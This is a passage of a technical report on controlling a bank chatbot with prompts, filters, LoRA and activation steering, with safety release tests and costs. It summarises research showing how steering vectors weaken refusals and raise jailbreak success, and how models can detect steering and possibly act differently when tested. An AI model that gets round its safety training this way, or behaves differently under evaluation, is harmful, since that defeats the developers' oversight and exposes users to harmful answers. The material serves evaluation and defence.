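Firmer wording made almost no difference. The worked examples helped more, but made the models somewhat worse at handling tricky permitted requests. The filter, a small model named GPT-4.1 Nano, stopped nearly all plainly forbidden requests but was much less reliable with subtle ones. Across the five models it was tested with, it raised correct refusals of disguised requests to 54–61 percent, but lowered correct handling of tricky permitted requests to 35–38 percent.

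The paper's text gives a better result for the filter than its results table does, at over 96 percent on both plain and disguised requests. A separate table, which scores the filter by itself, lists 54 percent on disguised requests, so the lower figures are probably right.

A different filter would make different mistakes. At the financial firm, GPT-4.1 Nano caught 53 percent of disguised requests and let through 31 percent of tricky permitted ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 84 percent of the disguised requests and let through 29 percent of the tricky permitted ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, caught only 9 percent of the disguised requests but let through 79 percent of the tricky permitted ones. The researchers wrote both kinds to be confusing, so they would be a small part of a real bank's traffic. GPT-4.1 Nano's mistakes on ordinary questions may be a bigger concern, because it blocked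 6 of 35 plainly permitted ones at the financial firm.

### What counts as breaking a rule

Choi and colleagues count a forbidden request as handled correctly only if the chatbot explicitly refuses it and the reply breaks no rule. For example, a chatbot might answer "Should I buy the bond fund?" with the fund's fee, its terms and a suggestion to see a licensed adviser. That reply gives no investment advice, but it would count as a failure because it contains no explicit refusal.

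This affects the results a great deal. In a breakdown of replies to plainly forbidden requests, 26 percent were proper refusals, 63 percent didn't refuse but broke no rule according to the judge, and 11 percent broke a rule. For disguised requests, the figures were 9, 66 and 25 percent. Choi and colleagues take the large middle group as a sign that the models didn't recognise the requests as forbidden. That may be true, but failing to recognise a forbidden request is a different problem from recommending a fund.

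Another analysis in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the finding that most unrefused replies broke no rule. The researchers sorted the failures on disguised requests by type and classed 80 to 83 percent of those by two open models as direct violations. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often refused and then gave the forbidden answer anyway. The true rate of violations on disguised requests could be about a quarter or well over half.

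The bank would have to settle this before comparing controls on its own questions. A steering vector that produces refusals would score well on a test that rewards refusing, even if a factual answer that stopped short of advice would serve customers better.

### Fine-tuning on other organisations' rules

LoRA did far better in Choi and colleagues' study than in the workplace test. Choi and colleagues trained two small models on 4,121 questions and answers from seven of the organisations, keeping only answers that fully followed the rules. They then tested the models on the eighth, a telecom company whose rules were not used in training. The table also shows GPT-4.1 Nano's results as a filter on the same company's questions.

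| | Plainly permitted | Tricky but permitted | Plainly forbidden | Disguised forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 97% | 86% | 24% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA | 97% | 90% | 72% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B, prompt only | 100% | 88% | 28% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B with LoRA | 87% | 94% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano as a filter | 90% | 24% | 100% | 84% |

The filter caught more forbidden requests, but LoRA was much better at distinguishing them from tricky permitted ones. Gemma's drop on plainly permitted requests was 4 out of 30.

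Since the models had never trained on the telecom company's rules, they presumably still needed them in the prompt. The models seem to have learned from LoRA how to obey any written prohibition, so a bank whose rules change could edit the prompt without training again. But they may also have learned to spot the researchers' disguises, because the researchers used the same six techniques to disguise questions for every organisation. Real customers might phrase their questions differently.

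The results probably differ from the workplace test because of the training examples. Small models rarely refuse requests that an organisation forbids, so they learn something new from examples of correct refusals. Mittal and colleagues' examples contained only answers the model could already write. A bank that tries LoRA should therefore focus on examples of what the model gets wrong.

Nobody has tested steering on these questions, so the table has no row for it. The earlier CAST results aren't comparable because the harmful and harmless prompts used there were much easier to tell apart.

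### Prompting's lead on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which scored several of the trained vectors described earlier, compares steering with other methods on the same scale. It tested how well each method could work a concept into answers to ordinary requests, using 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for each concept. The other methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. For each steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the test requests and scored the best one on the other half.

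The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks that AxBench gives each answer:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. The table gives the averages with steering applied at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. Most steering methods did better at that layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 1.08 |
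| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Prompting performed best overall, followed by fine-tuning and then steering. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction and uses it both to detect a concept and to add it. ReFT-r1 did as well as LoRA, but the simple difference-in-means vector did much worse.

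The ranking of the methods depends partly on how they are classified. Wu, Arora and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small function that edits the activations of prompt tokens. If LoReFT counts as steering, then steering matched prompting on the smaller model and beat LoRA on both models.

Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, while most other methods hardly changed. Bigger models are better at following instructions, so the gap between prompting and the other methods could be even wider for the models companies deploy.

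We can't conclude much from these scores about enforcing the bank's ban on advice. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that prompts work well for getting a model to do things but poorly for getting it to refuse. A method that scores below prompting on AxBench could therefore still be useful for enforcing a prohibition.

Simple vectors did much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. A difference-in-means vector scored a text containing a concept higher than one without it 94 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a prompted language model. The bank might therefore get more out of a vector as a filter that recognises requests for investment advice, with other software handling the reply.

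### Training a vector to add and remove a concept

The same group soon narrowed the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that earlier vectors did badly because of how researchers trained them. The usual loss only rewards a vector for making one good answer more likely. Their method, RePS, compares two answers to each request, one with the concept and one without it, and trains the vector both to promote the concept and to suppress it.

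When the software adds the vector, the answer with the concept should win:

Δ₊ = *β*₊ × (average log-probability of the concept answer) − (average log-probability of the plain answer)

When it removes the vector's direction from the activations, the plain answer should win:

Δ₋ = *β*₋ × (average log-probability of the plain answer) − (average log-probability of the concept answer)

The averages are per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. Each *β* is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds the wanted answer much less likely than the other. The loss is then

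loss = −log *σ*(Δ₊) − log *σ*(Δ₋)

where *σ* squashes any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as both differences rise. An earlier method also used pairs of answers but penalised the steered model for straying far from the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues dropped that penalty, since steering is often meant to produce answers the original model would hardly ever give.

To remove the direction, the software calculates

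*h′* = *h* − (max(*h·v*, 0) / (*v·v*)) × *v*

If *v* is (1, 1, 0) and an activation is (3, 1, 2), then *h·v* is 4 and *v·v* is 2, so the software subtracts 2*v* and leaves (1, −1, 2). It doesn't change an activation of (−3, 1, 2), which already points away from the concept. The bank could find a direction for investment advice and remove it, instead of adding a direction for refusal. This might stop the chatbot recommending funds without making it refuse.

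RePS beat the usual training at adding concepts on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. It matched the usual training at suppressing concepts on the Gemma 2 models and beat it on the larger Gemma 3 models. RePS scored 0.89 at adding concepts on Gemma 2 9B, nearly three times the score of difference-in-means but still below prompting. Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors scored about the same as RePS on the 9B model, and they beat AxBench's figure for prompting on Gemma 2 2B. A well-trained vector may now be as good as a prompt at adding concepts, at least on small models.

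### The case for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Shukla used to break down steering vectors, is meant to separate the concepts in an activation. As Zhang and colleagues explain, models seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The autoencoder's first half turns an activation of a few thousand numbers into a much longer list that is almost all zeros. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own fixed vector. The second half multiplies each vector by its entry and adds the results to rebuild the activation. The autoencoder is trained to make this copy accurate while using few features. It therefore provides many ready-made steering vectors, if someone can work out what each one stands for.

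AxBench took its concepts from labels a language model had written for such features, and the features' vectors scored poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the labels were part of the reason. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag whose posts activated it most reliably, then steered with the features from the 50 best matches.

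With the new labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, though still worse than prompting. This is good evidence that AxBench's results understated how well the vectors steer, but weaker evidence that steering can enforce policies. The researchers chose topics that had a good feature, whereas a bank would start with a rule that may have no matching feature. The approach also steered Llama 3.1 8B poorly.

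Steering a model to give a required warning could make it add the warning to unrelated answers. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an "alcohol" feature gave the right answer and then urged the user to drink responsibly. A bank that steered its chatbot towards risk warnings might find them in answers about opening hours. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than for a deployed product.

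### Using steering to strengthen a prompt

The workplace test left it unclear whether steering reliably improves on a prompt. *DIAL* (2026) offers stronger evidence, but for instructions about style and format rather than company policy. It trains an adapter, a small extra network that reads a written instruction and changes the model's activations at one layer. One adapter can handle many instructions, including new ones. The adapter needs a training run, as LoRA does, but the model's weights stay frozen and the operator can adjust how strongly each instruction applies while the model runs.

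The training uses the model's own reaction to prompts. For each token, the software compares the model's probabilities with the instruction in the prompt and without it, then combines them:

target probability ∝ (probability without instruction)^(1 − *α*) × (probability with instruction)^*α*

Here *α* is the level of adherence. Suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 20 percent without the instruction and 60 percent with it. At *α* = 1, the target probability of "no" is 60 percent, the same as with ordinary prompting. At 0.5 it is about 38 percent, and at 2 it is 90 percent. A chatbot could use this formula directly, but it would have to run the model twice for every token. The adapter learns to approximate the result in a single run, for values of *α* between 0.5 and 2.

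For each token, the adapter uses the instruction and the latest activations to compute a direction and a minimum for the activation's projection onto that direction. If the projection is below the minimum, the adapter raises it to the minimum and then adjusts the activation's length. Otherwise it changes nothing. This is similar to the activation capping described earlier, except that the adapter recomputes the direction and the minimum for every token.

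On AxBench's concepts with Gemma 2 9B, the adapter alone scored 1.06 at its highest level, about the same as prompting (1.05), and the two together scored 1.20. The researchers also trained a version on nearly 100,000 varied instructions and tested it on 541 requests with requirements that software can check, such as answering in JSON. The table shows the share of requests for which a reply met every requirement. The adapter's level was set to 2 alone and 1 with a prompt.

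| Model | Neither | Prompt | Adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.6% | 72.8% | 53.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 72.3% | 49.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 73.6% | 47.5% | 75.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.0% | 61.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 9.8% | 83.4% | 57.1% | 85.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 8.5% | 53.4% | 40.9% | 65.1% |

The adapter couldn't replace the prompt on any of the six models, but adding it to the prompt improved compliance on five of them. The gains ranged from about 2 points to nearly 12 and were largest on the models that followed prompts worst. Software checked compliance, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement. The training data included 376 of the 541 requests, though without the same instructions attached, and the gains were similar on the rest.

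Stolfo and colleagues' simpler vectors improved on a prompt in only one of four models. The difference may come from varying the edit from token to token, or from training on far more instructions.

The adapter's ability to weaken an instruction is less useful for a prohibition. *DIAL* suggests, as one possible use, a chatbot told not to give investment advice, and illustrates it with invented replies that become more cautious as the level rises. At a low level, the chatbot tells the customer that the stock might go up, which a bank would be unlikely to allow. The paper does not test that rule or any other company prohibition, and it leaves training the adapter to steer away from a topic for future work.

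## Testing for side effects and weakened safety

A steering vector that makes the chatbot follow the bank's rules can also change how it handles other requests, including those for help with crimes that the bank's policy never mentions. The bank relies on the model's original safety training to handle those requests. Steering leaves that training in the weights but can keep it from taking effect. The bank therefore has to test the steered model as if it were a new one, even when the vector seems unrelated to safety.

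### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) took the position of a developer who wants a more useful chatbot. They used harmless data to build two vectors for three open chat models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. The helpfulness vector reduces needless refusals. They built it the same way as CAST's refusal vector, but reversed the direction. The JSON vector makes the model answer in JSON and is built with Stolfo and colleagues' method. Both vectors had the intended effect when the researchers applied them to every request.

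| Model | Valid JSON | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% → 74% | 9% → 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% → 69% | 2% → 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 69% → 81% | 18% → 1% |

The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests and had a classifier count the harmful answers. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 2 percent of the requests without steering and 38.5 percent with the helpfulness vector (an appendix gives 4 and 36 percent). With the vector, it also refused two fewer of every 100 harmless requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The JSON vector raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 11.5 percent.

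Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. Under one automated attack, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 77 percent to 95 percent with the helpfulness vector and to 89 percent with the JSON vector. Two weaker attacks also succeeded more often, but the researchers tried those on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10 to 14 percent, amounts to two requests.

Unsurprisingly, a reversed refusal vector also weakened refusals of harmful requests. The JSON result is more worrying for the bank because the JSON vector has no obvious link to safety, and neither do vectors for a formal tone or for risk warnings. But the size of the JSON effect is uncertain. On a second set of harmful requests, the JSON vector lowered refusals by 2 to 15 points, depending on the model, according to one classifier, and by 3 to 5 points according to another. Even for the unsteered Llama 3, the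 measured refusal rate was 25 percent with one classifier and 86 percent with the other. The bank should have people read a sample of the replies instead of trusting one classifier.

### Why the first few tokens matter

Xiong and colleagues think steering does its damage at the very start of a reply. On this view, safety training mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", it tends to go on refusing, and a different opening leads just as naturally to an answer. The rate of harmful answers is then roughly

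harmful answers = share of openings that aren't refusals × share of those that turn harmful

Suppose a model opens 98 percent of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and 80 percent of the rest turn harmful. It then gives a harmful answer 1.6 percent of the time. If steering lowers the share of refusing openings to 60 percent, that rate rises to 32 percent, even though replies that don't open with a refusal are no more likely to turn harmful than before. A vector that steers the model toward JSON output could have this effect even if it has no connection to harm, because a reply that opens with a curly bracket can't open with a refusal.

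Researchers compared the token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models on a set of harmful replies. The gap was widest in the first few tokens and then levelled off, but this doesn't prove that the early changes cause the harmful answers.

Steering may also make the model represent a harmful request as harmless. A linear probe for harmfulness scores each activation *h* as *w·h*, and adding a steering vector *v* at strength *α* changes every score by *α*(*w·v*). Suppose *w* is (1, 0, 1) and any score above 1 counts as harmful. A request at (1, 2, 0.5) scores 1.5. Adding the vector (−1, 3, 0) at a strength of 1 lowers the score to 0.5, so the request now counts as harmless. On a two-dimensional map of Llama 3's activations, about 60 percent of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with either vector. Xiong and colleagues caution that the map is only an illustration, since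 reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts the distances.

### Refusing plain requests but not disguised ones

A developer could correct the shift in that score by removing the part of the vector that affects refusal of harmful requests, but this might not solve the whole problem. Goyal and Daumé tested this remedy along with four other steering methods in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, a study of specificity, which means changing the intended behaviour and nothing else. They wanted to reduce over-refusal, as when a model won't explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

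They checked whether each steered model kept its general abilities and still handled plainly harmful requests safely, both with and without a jailbreak prompt before the request. To protect safety, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behaviour used to build the vectors. The table shows the results for difference-in-means vectors.

| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
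|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have found little loss of safety in three of the four models. The losses were much larger on the jailbreak test, which combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests. All five methods made all four models less safe on that test.

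The remedy starts with one vector for needless refusals, *v*, and another for justified refusals, *r*. It makes the first perpendicular to the second:

*v*(new) = *v* − ((*v·r*) / (*r·r*)) × *r*

If *v* is (2, 1, 0) and *r* is (1, 0, 0), the new vector is (0, 1, 0). The software then removes the new vector's direction from the model's activations. With this method, the rate of safe replies to plain harmful requests stayed within 3 points of the unsteered rate or improved, but the rate of safe replies to jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points.

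Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason. Jailbreak prompts disguise harmful requests, and the activations for these disguised requests were much closer to those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests will therefore tend to make it refuse fewer disguised harmful ones too.

Steering weakened refusals of plain harmful requests much more in Xiong and colleagues' study than in Goyal and Daumé's. This is probably because Goyal and Daumé chose each vector's strength and position partly to preserve refusals, while Xiong and colleagues chose the strength of their helpfulness vector mainly for the quality of ordinary answers. The bank can also choose its settings partly to preserve refusals, but it should include disguised harmful requests in the tests it uses to choose them.

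### Effects on behaviour nobody was steering

Steering can also change behaviours other than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered models to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then tested them on 18 datasets covering areas such as flattery, honesty, moral judgement and political views. Their main experiments used five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

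They summarise the side effects in one number:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Entanglement is the root-mean-square change in score across all datasets outside the steered behaviour. Squaring the changes keeps gains and losses from cancelling. If steering raises one score by 10 points, lowers another by 10 and leaves two unchanged, the average change is zero but the entanglement is about 7 points.

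Social behaviour, such as flattering the user or favouring particular brands, was the most easily disrupted, with some scores worsening by up to 76 percent. Steering to reduce hallucination moved some models' political answers up to 28 percent to the left and others' up to 25 percent to the right. Reasoning scores hardly moved, with entanglement (a measure of side effects) below 2 percent. A bank that tested only its steered chatbot's reasoning would therefore miss most of these effects.

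The refusal results come from tests that removed refusal, so they don't show what would happen if the bank added it. Siu and colleagues didn't test adding refusal because an always-on vector causes blanket refusals.

They also used a check that takes little compute and that the bank could copy. For each layer and strength, they measured how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary requests, using a measure called KL divergence, and rejected any setting that averaged more than 0.1. For example, if a model would choose one token 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, shifting the split to 75 and 25 percent gives a divergence below 0.1, while shifting it to 70 and 30 percent gives one above 0.1. Without this check, steering for refusal and hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled.

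### What multiple-choice tests miss

Researchers often measure a model's abilities with multiple-choice questions because software can mark them instantly. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn that such tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. In November 2026 they reported steering 16 models of up to 8 billion weights to try to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger. They found no single setting that worked across a whole family of models without breaking some of them.

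*SteeringSafety* found a small effect on reasoning, which may understate the effect on longer answers because its main reasoning tests are multiple choice. A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, while an answer to a customer may run to 200. Suppose steering has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an error at each token, and the errors are independent. Then 0.5 percent of one-token answers would contain an error, compared with about 63 percent of 200-token answers.

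Fine-tuning can produce the same mismatch. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, used LoRA to train models to report when someone was steering them. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 74 to 51 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and from 83 to 13 percent on grade-school maths problems that it had to work through in writing.

### Fine-tuning can weaken safety too

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning on commonly used datasets could weaken a model's safety training, so the bank shouldn't assume that fine-tuning is the safer choice. Xiong and colleagues cite this finding as a parallel to their own.

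In a more recent example, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1 percent of a set of harmful requests before the LoRA training for detecting steering and 23 percent after it, with no steering applied in either case. The task did not call for harmful answers, and half the training data consisted of ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's general abilities.

The choice of training data seems to affect safety a great deal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion weights on examples of either sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) or hallucination. On one safety test, the models trained on sycophancy gave harmful answers to 8, 20 and 48 percent of requests, compared with 61, 72 and 91 percent after training on hallucination. A bank wouldn't use either dataset, but the results show that datasets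 that don't teach crime can lead to very different rates of harmful answers.

Tang and colleagues mainly studied preventative steering, in which the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training so that the weights don't have to learn it. With hallucination data, steering at the highest strength cut harmful answers on the same safety test to between 4 and 22 percent. On a different safety test, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly a quarter to two fifths of unsafe requests. With sycophancy data, the method improved results on some safety tests and worsened them on others, while MMLU scores hardly changed. Because results varied this much between tests, one safety test is not enough to evaluate either kind of control.

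None of these studies compares the safety of runtime steering and fine-tuning under equal conditions. Tang and colleagues tried both, but they ran the safety tests only on the fine-tuned models. They applied runtime steering to the original models, which showed much less of the unwanted traits to begin with. A fair comparison would start with two copies of one model, use LoRA on one and a steering vector on the other to reach the same compliance with a rule, and run the same safety tests on both. The bank could do this for its own rules, and until it does, it has no good reason to think either method is safer.

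### Ways to reduce the damage

The most direct remedy is to include the behavior that should stay the same in the vector's training examples. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their helpfulness vector for Llama 3 from 50 harmless requests with helpful replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. The table compares the rebuilt vector with the original, using figures from their appendix.

| Llama 3 | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, automated attack |
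|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4% | 73% |
| Original helpfulness vector | 36% | 93% |
| Vector from mixed examples | 5% | 76% |

The new vector removed most of the damage. But Goyal and Daumé also included examples of proper refusals when building their vectors, and still found large safety losses on jailbreaks. The difference could come from the models, the attacks or how the two groups built their vectors, so the bank should treat mixed examples as a good start and test the result.

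Another approach changes how the software applies the vector. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, point out that many activations can have the same position along the steering direction, and that some of them disturb other concepts less. Their method, COAST, first scales the activation *h* and the steering direction *d* to a length of 1. It then looks for the new activation *x* that minimises

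damage = (*x* − *h*)ᵀ *Σ* (*x* − *h*)

with the length of *x* fixed at 1 and *d·x* fixed at the chosen level. The matrix *Σ* comes from the model's activations on ordinary text and makes changes costly in the directions that such text uses most.

For example, let *h* be (0, 1, 0), let the direction for formality be (1, 0, 0), and let the direction for harmfulness be (0.6, 0, 0.8). Turning the activation straight towards formality until *d·x* is 0.6 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), which also raises the projection onto harmfulness from 0 to 0.36. The activation (0.6, 0.66, −0.45) also has a *d·x* of 0.6, but keeps the projection onto harmfulness at 0. Lowering the third number cancels the effect on harmfulness, and lowering the second from 0.8 to 0.66 keeps the length at 1.

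At the same level of steering success, COAST kept accuracy on ability tests up to 20 percent higher than simple addition did, and it added at most 4 percent overhead to running the model. But steering success in that comparison meant getting the model to answer harmful requests. The result is good evidence that COAST protects abilities, but the comparison did not test whether it protects refusals. Nguyen and colleagues allow the developer to give some directions more weight than others, so a bank could try protecting the direction for harmfulness.

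In 2024, Stickland and colleagues proposed training the model beforehand to tolerate steering. This gives up the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged, and the trained model needs the same checks as any other fine-tuned model.

Conditional steering limits side effects by leaving most requests untouched. In *SteeringSafety*, it was usually about as effective as steering without the KL check and caused fewer side effects. But it worked poorly for bias, because the test that decides when to steer switched the vector on for too many ordinary requests. When conditional steering was used to make Llama 3.1 8B stick to the facts in its prompt, the model still became more biased and answered some harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused.

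A tone vector has to act on nearly every request, so the bank might switch it off only when a probe detects a harmful request. This should work for plain harmful requests, which Xiong and colleagues' probes identified accurately. It would be less reliable for jailbreaks, whose activations resemble those of harmless requests.

### Can a model notice or resist steering?

Steering may also fail because the model corrects for it partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability by describing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation while still being steered.

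Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of replies, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. None of the models restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. Much of this self-correction seems to be a reaction to the text already written, because an unsteered model also corrected itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time when the researchers gave it an off-topic opening to continue. But that reaction can't fully explain how well the text stayed on topic after a correction.

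McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same tendency could interfere with useful steering. A vector for a formal tone would rarely produce text that looks like a mistake to correct, so the risk for the bank is probably small, but it could grow if the policy prompt tells the chatbot to stay on topic. When the researchers added an instruction to notice and correct any drift, the share of successful recoveries in Llama 3.3 70B rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. A bank that uses a prompt and a vector together should check that neither weakens the other's effect.

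A model can learn to detect steering without learning to resist it. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's study, models without special training reported steering at most 8 percent of the time. After training, the best model reported it 95.5 percent of the time and never reported steering when there was none. Yet when steered towards wrong answers, the five trained models tested gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than their untrained versions did. A model that detects steering might also change its behaviour in response, which would invalidate a test that steers the model only during the evaluation. The bank can avoid this by testing exactly the configuration that customers will use.

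### The release tests

The bank should run each test on two versions of the chatbot with the same weights, policy prompt and settings, one without steering and one with every steering vector and condition switched on together. If the bank is seriously considering LoRA, it should also run the same tests on the fine-tuned model. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

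Before testing, the bank should decide how large a change it will accept, because the size of that change determines how many requests it needs. Suppose the unsteered chatbot gives harmful answers to 2 percent of harmful requests. With 400 requests for each version, the bank has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise only if the steered chatbot's rate reaches about 6 percent. Detecting a rise to 3 percent would take about 3,800 requests for each version, though using the same requests for both can reduce that number.

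| Test | What to give both versions | Hold the release if the steered version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | At least two public safety test sets, with people reading a sample of replies | Gives more harmful answers |
| Disguised harmful requests | Public jailbreak test sets that played no part in building the vector | Gives more harmful answers |
| Needless refusals | Permitted questions about the bank's products, and harmless requests with alarming words | Refuses more of them |
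| Ordinary requests | Typical customer questions, comparing next-token probabilities | Changes them by more than the chosen limit |
| Written ability | Maths with full working, and long answers about fees and terms | Makes more errors or drifts off the question |
| Other behaviour | Tests of flattery, product bias, honesty, prejudice and political views | Moves beyond the chosen limit in either direction |
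| Resistance | Long conversations with the full policy prompt | Restarts or contradicts itself more often |

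## Costs of building, serving and changing each kind of control

Most of the bank's spending on steering will go on writing examples, judging answers and repeating the release tests. The bank will have to repeat some of this work whenever the model changes. The steering vector itself needs almost no memory or arithmetic, so steering can look like the cheapest control after a policy prompt if only those are counted. How much steering slows the chatbot depends mainly on the software that runs the model.

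### What each control adds to the model

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 8 billion weights, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, a steering vector for one layer takes 8 KB, and separate vectors for all 32 layers take 256 KB.

LoRA stores two thin matrices beside each weight matrix it adapts. If a weight matrix turns *k* numbers into *d* numbers, a LoRA of rank *r* adds *r*(*d* + *k*) weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, *d* + *k* comes to 81,920 over the seven weight matrices in a layer, so a rank-16 LoRA on all of them has

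16 × 81,920 × 32 ≈ 42 million weights

That is 84 MB, about 10,000 times the size of a one-layer vector, and is typical for a LoRA adapter. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports a median rank of 16 across 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven models. The median file for a model with 8 billion weights was 160 MiB, which is the size of 42 million weights stored at 32 bits each. Full fine-tuning produces a new 16 GB copy of the model.

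A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare safeguards. By this rule, the model performs about 16 billion operations per token, and steering one layer takes another 4,096 additions if the software multiplies *v* by *α* beforehand.

| Control | Memory | Extra operations per token |
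|---|---|---|
| Steering, one layer | 8 KB | 4,096 |
| Steering, all 32 layers | 256 KB | 131,072 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 84 MB | 84 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | None |
| Policy prompt of 2,000 tokens, cached | About 260 MB | About 1 billion |
| Filter with 4 billion weights | 8 GB | 8 billion |

### What it takes to build one

Lee and colleagues report that most of their CAST experiments take less than an hour to repeat, with most of that time spent on the automatic search for the condition's layer and threshold. But they chose the refusal vector's strength and layers by hand and checked every test item themselves.

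The bank's own search could easily take longer. Trying five layers at ten strengths on 200 questions produces 10,000 answers. Another model can judge most of them, but if staff read one in twenty at a minute each, they will spend more than eight hours on one vector. The safety tests can add thousands of requests for each version of the chatbot.

LoRA usually needs thousands of complete answers instead of the dozens of contrast pairs used for steering, but it can be trained on modest hardware. Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, trained a LoRA for a 27-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB GPU by keeping the original weights at 8 bits. Full fine-tuning needs much more memory, about 16 bytes per weight with the usual optimiser, or 128 GB for the bank's model, not counting activations.

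A policy prompt or a prompted filter takes an afternoon to write, but it has to pass the same compliance and safety tests as a steering vector or a LoRA. Skipping the training run therefore reduces the total work less than one might expect.

### Changing activations inside a fast server

The bank would probably run its model on an inference server such as vLLM, an open-source program that handles requests from many customers at once. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *vLLM Hook v1* that the standard version of vLLM doesn't let users read or change activations, so steering requires a plug-in or a modified server.

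A badly designed steering plug-in can slow generation considerably. Producing a token takes many small GPU operations, and having the CPU start each one wastes time. vLLM therefore records these operations in advance as a CUDA graph and replays them for each token. A research tool that stops partway through the model to run its own code can't use the recording. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with two such tools, NNsight and TransformerLens, and the time between tokens rose by 154 and 443 percent. Their own system, which builds the steering into the recording, added 1.2 percent.

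The server also combines tokens from many customers into one large array. If only some customers need the vector, the software must add it only to their rows. OrigaMI does this with a grid with one bit for each pair of request and intervention. The server updates the grid at every step, and the recorded operations read it to find the right rows. vLLM Hook, IBM's plug-in, lets each request set its own vector, layers and strength. Requests from customers and from the bank's licensed advisers could therefore share a batch.

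Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured how steering affected the throughput of a small model with 1.5 billion weights on one GPU. They used vectors of zeros so that steering couldn't change the length of the answers.

| Steering | Tokens per second, up to 128 tokens | Tokens per second, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 7,563 |
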